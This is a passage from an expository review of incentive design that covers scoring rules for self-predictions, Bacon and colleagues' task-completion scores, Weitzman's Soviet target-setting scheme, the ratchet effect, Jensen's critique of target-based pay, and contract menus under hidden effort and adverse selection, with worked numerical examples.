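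A principal who wants the full set of probabilities can still get close to alignment. Suppose the company pays the Brier score plus k times the value of the outcome. With three outcomes, an honest agent's expected Brier score is between 1/3 and 1, so she can gain at most 2/3 by choosing a more predictable action. If she has no action costs of her own, the company loses at most 2/(3k) in expected value from her choice. With k = 1, the engineer earns 9 from the safe plan and 7.58 from skipping the tests, so she no longer takes the gamble. But she would also reject a slightly better gamble, with an 81% chance of launching early and a 19% chance of launching late, although it is worth 8.1 to the company. A larger k reduces the loss from such mistakes but makes the bonuses more expensive.

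The principal can choose from more rules when it knows that the agent can't take certain actions. For example, if an engineer can only delay a launch, and can't gamble with it, the rule only has to ensure that payments never fall as the outcome improves. Shi and colleagues likewise find a richer set of aligned rules when they restrict what agents can do or leave the principal's utility uncertain.

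### The cost of paying several agents

If a company wants forecasts from ten employees who cannot affect the launch, it can pay them cheaply with a market scoring rule, which Boutilier describes. The employees take turns changing the current forecast, and each receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. The intermediate scores cancel, so the total payment depends only on the first and last forecasts. With the Brier score and an opening forecast of 0.5, the company never pays more than 0.25 in total, however many people take part.

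Now suppose the employees can affect the launch. One of them raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second lowers it to 0.6. The second employee earns 0.4 more if the launch is late than if it is on time. Adding a success bonus to the score doesn't help, because she is paid the new forecast's score minus the old one's, and the bonus cancels out. Oesterheld and Conitzer similarly conclude that a mechanism meant to produce good recommendations must not let experts sell shares short, which means betting against the project, because short sellers profit when the project goes badly.

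An aligned scheme must ensure that each employee gains from success, or at least doesn't gain from failure. The employees' stakes then add up instead of cancelling. If the company pays each of ten employees the Brier score plus a bonus of 1, and all of them correctly forecast that the launch is certain, it pays 20 in total.

Shi and colleagues prove that no design avoids this problem. With n agents, any aligned mechanism will, in the worst case, cost the principal on the order of n times as much as one that isn't aligned. Wüthrich and colleagues describe the baseline for this comparison as the case in which the agents have no influence on the event. The extra money therefore pays for preventing bad behaviour, on top of what it costs to get honest forecasts.

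A fair comparison should hold the strength of the incentive fixed, since any principal can save money by shrinking all the payments. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in an erratum to the paper, give a corrected definition. A rule provides incentive c if, for every fixed answer the agent might give without thinking, there is some belief at which an honest report would earn her at least c more. Under the Brier score, the safest fixed answer is 0.5, which earns at most 0.25 less than an honest report, so the rule provides an incentive of 0.25. Adding a success bonus doesn't change this figure, because the agent receives the bonus whatever she reports. Cutting the payments to a tenth lowers the incentive to 0.025. In a mechanism with several agents, every agent must have an incentive of c, whatever the others report.

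The result is a worst case that a principal can often avoid by choosing whom to ask. If only two of the ten employees work on the product, the company can pay those two under aligned rules and use the cheap scheme for the other eight.

### Predicting when a task will finish

Many self-predictions concern a quantity, such as how many days a task will take. Bacon and colleagues took up the problem because of a system that IBM had used since 2009 for its internal software projects. For each task, a "Blue Sheet" recorded the manager's prediction of the effort required and the actual completion time. IBM scored both workers and managers on these figures and recognized the top scorers. Bacon and colleagues were cautious about drawing conclusions because much of the information was self-reported, but they saw some evidence that workers and managers were colluding.

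In the model, the worker and the manager each know something the company doesn't about how long a task will take if the worker does his best. The worker first tells the manager what he chooses to share. The manager then predicts a completion time z, and the worker finishes at an actual time x. The worker can delay by working slowly or by pretending that a finished task isn't done, up to some maximum time at which the delay would become obvious. Both then receive a score based on z and x.

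Bacon and colleagues want the scores to meet four requirements:

- The worker shares what he knows honestly.
- The manager reports the mean completion time under best effort, given everything she knows.
- The worker finishes as fast as he can, whatever the prediction was.
- The two can't raise their combined score by agreeing to mispredict or to slow down.

The second and third requirements are easy to meet on their own. Suppose the worker's score is 2z − x and the manager's is a constant minus (z − x)². For any given prediction, the worker earns more by finishing sooner. The manager loses in proportion to her squared error, so she reports the mean.

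But the worker gains 2 for every day that the manager adds to her prediction, so he has a reason to hide signs that the task will be quick. They can also collude. Suppose the task takes either 2 or 6 days, with equal chances. If both are honest, the manager predicts 4, the worker expects a score of 4, and the manager expects to lose 4 from her constant. If they agree that she will predict 8 and he will finish on day 8, his score rises to 8 and she loses nothing. The company gets a perfect prediction but waits 8 days for the work instead of an average of 4.

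### Savage's rule and Theorem 7

The statistician L. J. Savage worked out in 1971 what a rule must look like if reporting the mean is always best. Under a smoothness condition, it must have the form

S(x, z) = f(x) + G(z) + (x − z)G′(z),

where z is the reported mean, x is the actual value and G is a convex curve. The last two terms have the same form as the expected payment for a yes-or-no event. The function f depends only on what happens, so it can't affect the best report. It plays the part that the success bonus played for the product launch, and the principal can use it to reward better outcomes.

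An extra day of work changes the score by f′(x) + G′(z). In Theorem 7, Bacon and colleagues prove that a scoring system meets all four requirements exactly when

- the worker's score and the manager's score both have Savage's form,
- f′(x) + G′(z) is never positive for the worker, at any possible x and z, and
- the same sum is never positive when the two scores are added together.

The worker shares his information because his own score is also best, on average, when the prediction equals the mean. The second condition makes him finish promptly. The third makes the pair finish promptly when they act together, and their combined score also has Savage's form, so they have no reason to agree on a false prediction. To design such a system, a company can choose any convex G whose slope has an upper limit, then choose an f that falls at least as steeply as that limit.

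For tasks that take at most 10 days, one such rule is

S = −20x + 2xz − z².

Here G(z) = z² and f(x) = −20x. A worker who expects to take 4 days has an expected score of −64 if the prediction is 4 and −68 if it is 6. If his manager would otherwise have predicted 6, he gains 4 by telling her what he knows. Each day of delay changes his score by −20 + 2z, which lowers it by 12 when the prediction is 4 and leaves it unchanged only when the prediction is 10.

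Unlike a plain squared-error penalty, this rule gives the worker no reason to name a late date and wait for it. An honest prediction of 4 days scores −64 on average, while predicting 6 and always finishing on day 6 scores −84. If the manager's score follows the same rule, the delay lowers their combined score from −128 to −168, so she has no reason to go along with it. Because the rule has no x² term, the honest prediction has the same average score whether the task always takes 4 days or is equally likely to take 2 or 6.

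All these scores are negative. Adding a constant to a single task's score changes none of the comparisons, but the sign matters over a series of tasks. Bacon and colleagues give the example of a worker who can spend one hour on a task and score −1, or ten hours and score −2. If more tasks are waiting, he may prefer to take ten hours, because working fast would leave him nine hours in which to collect more negative scores. Bacon and colleagues therefore want the total score for each completed task to be at least zero.

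### Splitting a task into parts

A worker may be able to divide a task into subtasks and have the manager predict each one separately. This is useful to the company only if finishing the first part reveals something about the second.

Bacon and colleagues find that if every score must be non-negative, the worker always gains by splitting unrelated subtasks. Each score has to include a constant large enough to keep even the worst result from being negative, and a worker who splits the task in two collects that constant twice. They solve this by letting the scores for subtasks be negative and paying a separate bonus when the whole task is complete. The bonus is large enough to cover the worst total the worker could receive while doing his best, and he can collect it only once.

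The company can then use the constant in each score, C, to control how much splitting takes place. Suppose each of two subtasks takes 1 day or 3 days with equal chances. With some probability ρ the second takes exactly as long as the first, and otherwise its length is independent. Splitting earns the worker an additional C. It loses him 8, which is twice the product of the two mean times, because the score includes the square of the predicted time and the square of a sum is larger than the sum of the squares. It also gains him ρ², because he can use the first result to improve the second prediction. He therefore splits the task when

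C + ρ² ≥ 8.

At C = 7.5, he splits if ρ is above about 0.71. At C = 8 or more, he always splits, and the company pays for extra predictions that may give it no information.

Bacon and colleagues also simulated tasks with three subtasks, each task being equally likely to be easy or hard. In an easy task, each subtask took half a unit of time with probability p and one unit otherwise. In a hard task, these probabilities were reversed. A higher p made the subtasks more informative about each other. For each setting, they ran at least 10,000 trials of each of six ways to divide the work and assumed the worker would choose the most profitable one.

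When p was low, the worker did best by predicting the first subtask alone and the other two together. At about p = 0.7, it became better to see the first result before deciding whether to split the other two. He split them if the first subtask had been slow and kept them together if it had been quick. With p fixed at 0.8, he switched from one prediction for the whole task to three separate ones as C rose, and his average score rose too. The simulation supports the trade-off in the theory, but it has no real workers, so it can't show whether people would respond this way.

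The company might also want the pair to update a prediction as work proceeds, but Bacon and colleagues found no satisfactory way to score the updates. If the company averages the scores of all the predictions, the pair can submit many just before finishing, when they are nearly certain. If it asks for predictions at fixed intervals, the worker may slow down to fit in another one. If it weights each prediction by how long it stood, he may linger on the parts he can predict well.

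### The assumption that best effort is free

Theorem 7 assumes that the worker has no reason of his own to go slowly. Bacon and colleagues argue that incentives such as pay and promotion already encourage workers to do their best, so the score only has to avoid working against them. Their results also hold if the worker strictly prefers to work fast, but they don't cover a worker who finds speed tiring.

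Suppose each day of delay saves him effort worth 5 points. Under the rule above, if he could finish a task in 8 days, predicting 8 and doing his best earns him −96. If he predicts 10 and takes 10 days, he scores −100 but saves effort worth 10, for a net of −90. He therefore stretches the job by two days, and his prediction is still truthful. He has no reason to stretch a 4-day task to 10 days, because finishing it promptly earns −64 and stretching it would net −70.

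The company can fix this by charging 25 per day instead of 20. The extra 5 cancels what he saves by going slowly, and since it depends only on the actual time, it doesn't change his incentive to predict honestly. But the company has to know how much a day of delay is worth to him. It faces a harder problem when it must pay for effort it can't observe.

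## How can a manager be paid for both the target announced and the result delivered?

Many managers predict their own results when they help set a target, and they then receive a bonus for reaching it. This gives them a reason to understate what they can do. Suppose a factory manager receives 50 for meeting her output target, plus 0.5 for each unit above it and minus 2 for each unit below it. She knows she can make 110 units. A target of 110 would earn her 50, a target of 100 would earn her 55, and a target of 90 would earn her 60, so she tells her superiors that she can barely make 90.

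The economist Michael Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, describes a regional vice president of sales at a beverage company who forecast far too little demand for the quarter so that he could easily beat the figure. The region ran out of the company's main product during a holiday season. Jensen adds that superiors expect low figures and exaggerate in the other direction to compensate, so nobody has a reason to give an accurate figure.

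In a planned economy, planners need to know in advance roughly how much each enterprise will produce, because enterprises rely on one another for supplies. A shortage of an intermediate good can be a disaster, and an unexpected surplus may be almost worthless. Weitzman (1976), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, therefore argues that dropping the target and paying a fixed amount for each unit would not be enough. He studied a Soviet reform of 1971 that paid managers for the target as well as for the output.

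### Three coefficients

The scheme has three stages:

1. The planners give the enterprise a tentative target and a tentative bonus for meeting it. They also announce three coefficients, a, b and c.
2. The manager chooses her own target. Each unit above the tentative target adds b to her planned bonus, and each unit below it subtracts b.
3. At the end of the period, she receives the planned bonus plus a for each unit by which she exceeded her own target, or minus c for each unit by which she missed it.

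If the tentative target is t₀ with a bonus of B₀, and she chooses a target t and produces y, she receives

- B₀ + b(t − t₀) + a(y − t) if y is at least t,
- B₀ + b(t − t₀) − c(t − y) if y is below t.

The table shows her bonus when t₀ = 100, B₀ = 50, a = 0.5, b = 1 and c = 2.

| Target she chooses | Output 90 | Output 100 | Output 110 | Output 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
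| 100 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| 110 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 65 |
| 120 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 |

A manager who knows what she will produce earns the most by choosing that figure as her target. This requires a to be less than b, so that she earns more for a unit if she promised it, and b to be less than c, so that she loses by promising a unit she can't deliver. The Soviet instructions required a to be at least 30% below b and c at least 30% above it.

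Another unit of output earns the manager either 0.5 or 2, whatever target she has chosen, so she never gains by producing less in the current period. The scheme is therefore aligned in the sense of the previous section.

### The target under uncertainty

Usually the manager doesn't know exactly what she will produce. Suppose she is considering raising her target by one unit. If output turns out high enough to cover that unit, she receives b for it instead of a, a gain of b − a. If output falls short, she receives b for promising it and pays c for missing it, a loss of c − b. She should keep raising the target until the two possibilities balance. If P is the chance of meeting the target, this happens when

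P(b − a) = (1 − P)(c − b), or P = (c − b)/(c − a).

With a = 0.5, b = 1 and c = 2, raising the target by one unit adds 0.5 to her pay if she meets it and subtracts 1 if she misses, so she picks the target she has a 2/3 chance of meeting. If her output is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 140, she picks a target of 100.

Her target of 100 is a quantile, a level that her output will fall below with a fixed probability, here 1/3. It is not a forecast of her average output, which is 110. Another manager, whose output is equally likely to be anywhere from 95 to 110, would also choose 100, although her average is only 102.5. The planners therefore can't tell the two managers apart from their targets. The rules that Bacon and colleagues use for software tasks would reveal both averages.

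The planners can choose which quantile they learn. If a and c are equally far from b, as they are when both just meet the 30% requirement, the manager announces her median output. A higher penalty for missing the target leads her to announce a lower one. At c = 4, she announces a target she has a 6/7 chance of meeting, which is about 89 for the manager whose output ranges from 80 to 140.

Weitzman suggests that the planners choose the coefficients so that b reflects the value to the economy of another unit promised in advance, a the value of a unit that arrives unexpectedly, and c the cost of an unexpected shortfall of one unit. The manager then weighs the consequences of a high or low target as the planners would. The coefficient c should be relatively high for steel and other basic materials, because a shortfall holds up many other producers. Weitzman saw no evidence that Soviet planners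 had analysed the coefficients in this way.

As with the scoring rules for single events, the reward for an exactly right report can be small. In the example, the manager expects 50 if she chooses a target of 100, and 48.75 if she chooses 90 or 110. A modest outside reason to misstate the target by ten units could outweigh the 1.25 she would lose.

A risk-averse manager minds the penalty more than she enjoys the extra bonus, because the penalty comes when her pay is already low. Weitzman shows that she chooses a target she has at least a (c − b)/(c − a) chance of meeting. Planners who don't know how cautious she is can't work out the exact chance.

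### When the manager can change the output

So far the manager has had no control over output, just as the forecaster has none over rain. Weitzman then lets her raise output by working harder. Suppose each extra unit costs her effort worth d, which is more than a but less than c. She does better to make up a shortfall than to pay the penalty, but she has no reason to work for output beyond the target.

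A shortfall now costs her d per unit instead of c, so d replaces c in the formula. With d = 1.25, the chance that ordinary effort would be enough is

(1.25 − 1)/(1.25 − 0.5) = 1/3.

The manager whose ordinary output ranges from 80 to 140 now announces 120 instead of 100. Ordinary effort would reach 120 only a third of the time, but she makes up any shortfall, so she always delivers at least 120. Her average output rises from 110 to about 123.

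Planners who applied the original formula would think the manager had a 2/3 chance of meeting her target, when in fact she is certain to meet it. If they need reliable supplies, this certainty is more useful to them than an accurate forecast of what she would have produced anyway. But the target doesn't show how productive the factory is, since a manager who minds effort less may announce the same figure at a modest factory as another manager would at a better one.

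If d is below b, the linear model sets no limit on the target. Weitzman does not discuss this case, but the result follows directly from his assumptions. With d = 0.8, the manager gains 1 by promising another unit and loses at most 0.8, so she is better off raising the target however high it already is.

In practice, each extra unit of effort costs the manager more than the last. *Motivational and Information Aspects of the Reward Systems* (Wang, 1993) reviews a model by Miller and Thornton that allows for this. The manager chooses a target, sees how favourable conditions are, and then decides how hard to work. She sets the target so that her last unit of effort will cost her b on average.

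Suppose that adding e units to ordinary output costs her e²/40, so that the last unit costs e/20. With the same coefficients and the same range of ordinary output, she chooses a target of 125. What she does next depends on conditions:

- If ordinary output would be above 115, she adds 10 units and exceeds the target. At that point another unit would cost her more than the 0.5 it earns.
- If it would be between 85 and 115, she works just hard enough to produce 125.
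- If it would be below 85, she adds 40 units and still misses. Adding more would cost her more than the 2 per unit that she saves.

She produces exactly the target of 125 half the time, exceeds it five times in twelve and falls short of it one time in twelve. Because pay per unit drops from 2 to 0.5 at the target, many different conditions lead to the same output.

### The scheme in use

The evidence from Soviet enterprises is thin. Weitzman knew of sporadic reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding the procedure, and that planners were unsure how strictly to apply it when something unforeseen happened. According to Wang, the economist Conn observed in 1979 that Soviet managers mostly kept the tentative target. They may have feared that lowering it would hurt their careers and that raising it would mean more risk and effort, or the planners may already have set it high in anticipation.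 Whatever the reason, a manager who keeps the tentative target reveals little about her own expectations.

Wang also reviews an objection, raised by Loeb and Magat and by Conn, that managers have reason to lie if the planners use their targets to allocate capital. Suppose a factory can make 100 units with its present machines and 115 with a new one, and the planners give the new machine only to factories that promise at least 120. With the coefficients in the table, an honest manager who promises and makes 100 earns 50. If she promises 120, gets the machine and makes 115, she earns 70 for the plan and loses 10 for the shortfall, for a total of 60. The penalty for missing the target is too small to cancel her gain from the machine's extra output. Like the forecaster with a stake in the banquet hall, she cares about a decision that depends on her report.

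Companies have a similar problem with salespeople, whose forecasts help determine how much to produce and stock. In 1978 Jacob Gonik described a scheme at IBM Brazil that based a salesperson's bonus on both her forecast and her sales. Whatever she had forecast, she earned more by selling more, and she earned the most for a given level of sales if she had forecast it correctly. *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning* describes this as perhaps the best-known way to get salespeople both to disclose what they know and to work hard, and compares it with a menu of linear contracts.

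Laboratory experiments have given these schemes qualified support. In Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988), subjects who knew more than their superior about what they could produce understated it less under a truth-inducing scheme than under a conventional one that rewarded low targets. In a separate experiment, Waller (1988) found that a truth-inducing scheme reduced understatement among risk-neutral subjects but not among risk-averse ones. That fits Weitzman's analysis, in which a risk-averse manager chooses a lower target even when the coefficients give her no incentive to hide what she knows.

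### The ratchet effect

A manager who reports and delivers high output this year may face a higher target next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect. It gives her a reason to hold back output as well as to understate it.

Wang describes a simple model of it that Weitzman published in 1980. Suppose a manager earns 1 for each unit above her target, and next year's target moves 30% of the way from this year's target to this year's output. One extra unit now raises next year's target by 0.3, the following year's by 0.21, and so on. If she discounts future income at 10% a year, the higher targets cost her 0.75 in today's money, so the extra unit is worth only 0.25 to her. In general, a bonus of b per unit is worth

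b × i/(i + r),

where i is her discount rate and r is the share of this year's excess that the planners add to next year's target. The more patient she is, the more she holds back.

The Soviet reform was meant to limit this problem by fixing targets and coefficients for each five-year plan in advance. Weitzman thought this would help because good results would take longer to affect the manager's targets, but he couldn't confirm that planners kept to the arrangement. In lecture slides on Weitzman's model, Grigoriadis concludes that self-chosen targets did not work in practice because planners raised the target in the next period.

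A planner who commits in advance to a procedure for revising targets in light of results generally does better than one who keeps targets fixed, even though the manager takes the procedure into account. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, attribute this conclusion to Holmstrom (1982), in *Design of Incentive Schemes and the New Soviet Incentive Model*.

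Freixas and colleagues study what happens if the planner can't make such a commitment. Their model has two periods and a factory that is either ordinary or highly productive, and only its manager knows which. In each period, the planner offers a fixed payment or charge and a bonus per unit produced.

In a version of their example, a unit is worth 10 to the planner, after allowing for the cost of raising the money to pay for it. Making y units costs the ordinary factory y²/2 and the productive one y²/4. In the first year the planner offers 10 per unit minus a fixed charge of 50.

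- The ordinary factory makes 10 units and breaks even.
- The productive factory would make 20 units if it considered only this year, for a profit of 50.
- If the productive factory imitates the ordinary one and makes 10 units, its profit falls to 25.

Hiding its productivity therefore costs the factory 25 this year. But if it makes 20 units, the planner learns that it is productive and raises next year's charge to 100, taking all of its profit. If the planner believes it is ordinary, next year's terms stay the same and it can earn 50. The factory therefore does better to hide its productivity if it values next year's profit more than half as much as this year's. To stop a factory that values both years equally from hiding, the planner would have to pay a first-year bonus of at least 14.1 per unit, which is more than a unit is worth to the planner.

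But if every productive factory hid, the planner could no longer infer from low output that a factory was ordinary. The planner would then offer a lower bonus in the second year, which would make hiding less profitable. Depending on the first-year bonus, the productive factory may always hide, always reveal itself, or hide with some probability.

In the paper's regular case, where hiding high productivity costs more as the bonus rises, the best first-year bonus is at least as high as in a one-year relationship. The planner may pay extra to learn the factory's productivity sooner. Sometimes the planner's best choice is to set terms so harsh that only the productive factory operates in the first year.

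The planner would always do at least as well by committing to future terms. Freixas and colleagues suggest three reasons why planners often don't: a successor may not feel bound by the promise, long-term plans are expensive to design, and the planner may learn something new about the enterprise or the value of its output. They find that the ratchet effect also arises under the Soviet schemes, but leave open whether it is weaker there than under straight-line pay.

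### Jensen's case against paying on targets

Jensen argues that companies should keep budgets for planning but stop basing pay or promotion on them, because doing so leads managers to set low targets and manipulate results. At one heavy-equipment maker, managers shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands and completed them there at extra cost to book the sales in time for their bonuses.

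Jensen blames any jump, kink or curve in the line relating pay to performance. In 2001 Chrysler paid its dealers nothing if they sold less than 75% of their monthly target, $150 per vehicle if they came just short of the target, $250 if they met it, and $500 if they exceeded it by more than 10%. A dealer with a target of 100 who sold 90 cars in each of two months would earn $27,000. If he sold the same 180 cars as 60 in one month and 120 in the next, he would earn $60,000. In April Chrysler's sales fell by 18%, while the industry's fell by about 10%. Jensen infers that dealers who were going to miss the target delayed sales to May, although Chrysler's chief executive said only that worried dealers had ordered fewer vehicles and found the program hard to understand.

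His remedy is to make pay rise in a straight line with results, regardless of the target. A manager then has no financial reason to argue for a lower target or to move results from one year to another.

The Soviet scheme removes the manager's reason to announce a low target, at least within a single period, but her pay still has a kink at the target, so she can gain by shifting output between years. Suppose she is on course to produce 10 units more than her target. Delivering them now earns her 5, but if she can store them and include them in next year's target, they earn her 10. If she is on course to fall 10 units short, she can avoid a penalty of 20 by borrowing output from next year and lowering next year's target, which costs her only 10.

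Jensen considers the objection that targets make people work harder. He cites a review by the psychologist Edwin Locke, who counted more than 500 studies of goal setting and found that about 90% had positive results. In a survey of studies in real organisations, performance improved by 16% on average. Jensen answers that such studies rarely measure the harm from gaming. The one exception he found is a laboratory study by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma. When people fell just short of a goal, they lied about their performance 48% of the time if they were paid for reaching it and 34.8% of the time if they weren't. People who had only been told to do their best lied 14.8% of the time in similar circumstances. So taking targets out of the pay formula would probably reduce lying but not end it.

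Jensen's estimate of the benefits is much less secure. He suggests that productivity could rise by 50–100% where these problems exist, but he relies mainly on machine-shop records that one sociologist published in 1952, and he acknowledges that there are no good overall estimates.

Another reply to Jensen is that straight-line pay doesn't reward accurate forecasts. As Freixas and colleagues point out, it makes the truth only one of several equally good announcements for the manager, while the Soviet scheme makes it the single best one. Jensen expects managers with no reason to lie to give unbiased figures, but the sales vice president at the beverage company would lose nothing by naming a figure without studying the market. If he wanted to please his superiors or secure more stock, his pay wouldn't discourage him from exaggerating.

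A company can remove the kink and still reward the forecast. A rule of Savage's form might pay a manager zy/100 − z²/200 when she announces z and produces y. If she expects to produce 110 on average, she maximizes her expected pay by announcing 110. Each additional unit then adds 1.1 to her pay, whether output is above or below 110. Announcing 120 instead would lower her expected pay by 0.5.

This rule still rewards her for moving output between years. If she announces and produces 110 in each of two years, she earns 121 in total. If she instead moves 20 units from the first year to the second, and announces and produces 90 and then 130, she earns 125. Any rule that strictly rewards honesty about the mean has this effect, because its expected-score curve is convex. Only a straight line removes the gain completely, but it gives her no reason to forecast carefully. The company can flatten the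 curve to reduce the gain, but that also reduces the reward for an accurate forecast.

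## What does an honest forecast cost when effort is hidden?

When a company pays a manager to run a project, she usually knows more than the company does about the project's prospects (adverse selection), and the company usually can't see how hard she works (moral hazard). A proper scoring rule can still get an honest forecast from her. But the payments that keep her honest also affect how hard she works, and they may cost far more than the forecast is worth.

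### A menu of contracts is a scoring rule

Suppose the company offers the manager a choice of two contracts. Contract A pays 2 whatever happens. Contract B pays 5 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. The chance of success is 0.3 if she makes no effort and 0.6 if she does, and the effort costs her 0.5.

| Plan | Expected pay | Cost of effort | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no effort | 2 | 0 | 2 |
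| A, effort | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B, no effort | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| B, effort | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The manager takes B and works. The company never asked her for a forecast, but it can infer one from her choice. B pays more than A on average only if the chance of success is above 0.4, so a manager who takes B must be planning to work.

On a graph of expected pay against the probability of success p, contract A is a flat line at 2, and contract B is a line that rises from 0 to 5. They cross at p = 0.4. The upper edge of the two lines is flat up to 0.4 and then rises, so it is convex and is the expected-score curve G of a scoring rule. Under this rule, the manager reports a probability and gets A if it is less than 0.4 and B if it is more. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, since every report above 0.4 earns the same contract. A third contract that pays 4 for success and 1 for failure would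 reveal more about p, because she would choose it only if p was between 1/3 and 1/2.

Every proper scoring rule is a menu of bets. Papireddygari and Waggoner prove that every menu of contracts is also, in effect, a proper scoring rule, however many outcomes there are. The principal must first remove any contract that would never be the agent's best choice, whatever the agent believed. Economists already knew this about agents who only gather information, but Papireddygari and Waggoner found no earlier statement of it for agents who also take hidden actions.

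### The price of a flat contract

Contract B alone would have made the manager work, and adding A weakens her incentive. Under B alone, effort raises her expected pay by 1.5. With A available, effort raises it by only 1, because she can collect 2 for doing nothing. If effort cost her 1.2, she would work under B alone, but if offered both contracts she would choose A and stay idle.

If the company knows that effort costs the manager 0.5, the cheapest way to get it is to pay about 1.67 for success and nothing for failure, which averages 1 when she works. The company can also offer a flat contract worth up to 0.5 at no extra cost, since an idle manager would expect to earn that much from the success contract anyway. If the flat contract pays a larger amount a, the company must pay a manager who works a + 0.5 on average. Any increase above 0.5 in what it pays managers for admitting poor prospects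 therefore raises the pay of managers with good prospects by the same amount.

This agrees with the general result, noted by Papireddygari and Waggoner, that the principal can always minimise its costs with a single contract if the agent's action is hidden but she has no private information. They also work out which further contracts the principal can add without paying more. They assume limited liability, which means the agent never has to pay the principal. Without this assumption, the principal could often shift all the risk onto her and pay nothing on average.

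The same limit makes information expensive even when the agent can't influence the event. Suppose the television company has already chosen the more expensive script, and the producer's only job is to do market research that costs her 1. There is a 70% chance that the research will put the probability of a hit at 0.8 and a 30% chance that it will put it at 0.4, so the probability before the research is 0.68. In the cheapest scheme, she predicts a hit or a flop and is paid only if she is right. The prize for each prediction is inversely proportional to the outcome's probability before the research, so she gets 3.81 for correctly predicting a hit and 8.10 for correctly predicting a flop. If she skips the research and guesses, she expects 2.59 from either prediction, so the company must pay her 3.59 on average to make it worth her while to do research that costs her 1.

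When the producer also chooses the script, there seems to be no such formula. Papireddygari and Waggoner show that a computer can still find the cheapest menu efficiently, and that the menu needs only a small number of contracts.

### Why the low-cost firm keeps a surplus

Governments face both problems when they buy from a supplier or regulate a monopoly. Laffont and Tirole (1986) study a supplier that knows more about its costs than the buyer does and can reduce them through hidden effort (*Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*). As Sikdar describes it in *Targets & Resources*, the supplier announces an expected cost, and its pay then varies linearly with any overrun.

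To see how this works, suppose a firm would spend either 100 or 110 if it made no effort to save money. The two are equally likely, and only the firm knows which is true. Cutting costs by e takes effort worth e²/40. The buyer offers two contracts:

- The firm announces a cost of 80 and receives 95, whatever it spends.
- The firm announces a cost of 100 and receives 102.5, plus half of any overrun or minus half of any saving.

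Economists call the fixed-price contract high-powered because the firm keeps everything it saves. Either type of firm would cut costs by 20 under the fixed-price contract and by 10 under the sharing contract.

The low-cost firm makes a surplus of 5 from the fixed price, after spending 80 and making an effort worth 10. The sharing contract would also give it 5, so a tiny extra payment is enough to make it choose the fixed price. The high-cost firm breaks even under the sharing contract and would lose 5 under the fixed price. Each firm therefore truthfully announces exactly what it will spend, which is less than it would have spent without the contract.

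The buyer can't take away the low-cost firm's surplus of 5, because the firm could claim to have high costs and take the sharing contract. Its costs start out 10 lower, and that contract would let it keep half of the difference. If the buyer let firms keep a smaller share, the surplus would shrink, but the high-cost firm would make less effort. The table compares the menu with some alternatives.

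| Scheme | Payment to low-cost firm | Payment to high-cost firm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer repays all costs | 100 | 110 | 105 |
| One fixed price for both | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The menu | 95 | 102.5 | 98.75 |
| Buyer knows the firm's costs and sees its effort | 90 | 100 | 95 |

If the buyer repays all costs, firms earn no surplus and have no reason to lie, but they also have no reason to cut those costs. No other pair of linear contracts costs the buyer less than this menu, but the buyer still pays 3.75 more than with full information. Of this, 2.5 is the low-cost firm's surplus, averaged over the two types, and 1.25 comes from savings that the high-cost firm doesn't make.

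When there are many possible cost levels, the contracts are tangents to a curve, and the firm picks one through its announcement, just as a forecaster picks a tangent by reporting a mean under Savage's rule. *Information-eliciting compensation schemes* (Osband and Reichelstein, 1985) is an early economic treatment of pay designed to draw out what an agent knows.

The principal's best menu of contracts often doesn't give it a detailed forecast. In *Simultaneous Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, Gottlieb and Moreira (2011) let agents differ in how likely they are to succeed at each level of effort. The principal does best to pay a group of agents with poor chances the same constant amount and leave them no surplus. If agents are risk-neutral, it also offers a single contract to a middle group, whose pay varies with results and who keep some surplus. A strictly proper rule would tell these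 agents apart, but the principal would gain too little from the distinction to justify the cost.

Sikdar applies the idea to managers who exaggerate their targets to obtain capital, which was also a problem in the Soviet scheme. A funder gives more money to applicants who announce a high target, and normally splits the output equally with them. If an applicant promises 100 and falls short, the funder still takes 50, or the whole output if that is less than 50. An applicant who produces 80 therefore keeps 30 instead of 40. When output depends only on ability, effort and funding, this rule is enough to make weaker applicants announce low targets. When luck also plays a large part, a weak applicant may still promise 100, because her pay can't fall below zero.

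### Paying for bad news

An honest forecast of failure is especially useful if it comes early enough for the principal to act on it. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, ask what such warnings cost. In their model, a manager first decides whether to work hard. She then gets private information about how likely the project is to succeed and makes a report. The company may then cancel the project, in which case nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded.

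If the company never cancels the project, the manager's warning costs it nothing extra. The cheapest way to motivate a risk-neutral manager is to pay a bonus for success and ignore her report, so she gains nothing by lying or by telling the truth. To give her a strict reason to tell the truth, the company would have to pay more after bad signs, which would weaken her incentive to avoid them. The company can still use her report, for instance by licensing another firm's technology as a backup, because it will still see how her own project turns out.

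This changes if the company can cancel the project. Suppose a project can look hopeless, doubtful or promising, with a 0, 0.4 or 0.8 chance of success. If the manager works hard, at a cost to her of 8, the chances of it looking each way are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If she doesn't, they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The company earns 250 from a success and loses 250 from a failure, so it loses 50 on average by continuing a doubtful project. The table shows the cheapest pay scheme that makes her both work hard and report honestly.

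| Projects the company cancels | Bonus for success | Pay if cancelled | Average pay | Average profit after pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | – | 14 | 16 |
| Hopeless | 25 | 0 | 14 | 66 |
| Hopeless and doubtful | 50 | 20 | 32 | 58 |

Cancelling hopeless projects costs the company nothing extra, because a manager with no chance of a bonus will admit the truth for a token payment. But a manager with a doubtful project has a 0.4 chance of the bonus if she keeps quiet, so she will speak up only if the company pays her at least 40% of the bonus. Cancelled projects all look alike, so a manager with a hopeless project can claim the same payment. A manager therefore loses less pay by being lazy, and the company must double the bonus to keep her working, which also raises the payment for a cancelled project. Cancelling doubtful projects improves the company's average return by 10 but adds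 18 to the manager's pay.

Levitt and Snyder prove that cancelling some projects is always better than cancelling none. But if the company wants hard work, it should let some projects continue even though it expects them to lose money. A manager should earn the most for a success, less for a failure she warns about in time, and the least for a failure she doesn't warn about.

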